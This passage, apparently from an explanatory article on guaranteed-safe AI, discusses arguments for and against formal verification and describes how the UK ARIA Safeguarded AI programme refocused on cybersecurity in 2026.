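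Supporters accept that few engineers use formal methods today, which is some evidence that the methods are hard to apply. They argue that past use is a poor guide to future use, because AI will make proofs easier to produce and will give engineers a stronger reason to use them by making attackers more dangerous. The argument is convincing for software, where a proof can remove whole classes of vulnerability. But making proofs easier to produce does not fill gaps in our knowledge of biology or create agreement about what counts as harm.

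Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but he does not regard it as a substitute for other work on AI safety. He argues that developers who built only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be unable to compete with developers who did not limit themselves in this way.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple founded to put these ideas into practice. Ammann writes in the programme's updated plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original plan of early 2024 was to show that the most advanced AI could deliver economic value in business and safety-critical fields.

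ARIA has since cancelled Technical Area 2, the part of the programme that was to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning abilities the approach needed. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said that he had come to expect many of these abilities to arrive soon without special funding, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. ARIA put more effort into mathematical tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

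Early in the transition, ARIA expected the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, now lists cybersecurity as the main application. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann directs the programme. ARIA considers applications to its *Safeguarded AI* funding call every quarter and expects to support a small number of projects. The cut-off for the current round is 31 October 2026.

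The stated reason for the change was the speed of progress in AI, so the change does not show that modelling the physical world has failed. But the new focus is on the kind of system where the critics' objections are weakest. A program's behaviour follows from its code and the machine that runs it, and engineers can describe both far more completely than they can describe a living cell. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be good evidence that AI can make proofs practical, but little evidence that anyone can write an adequate world model for medicine or a safety specification for an AI system that acts across society.
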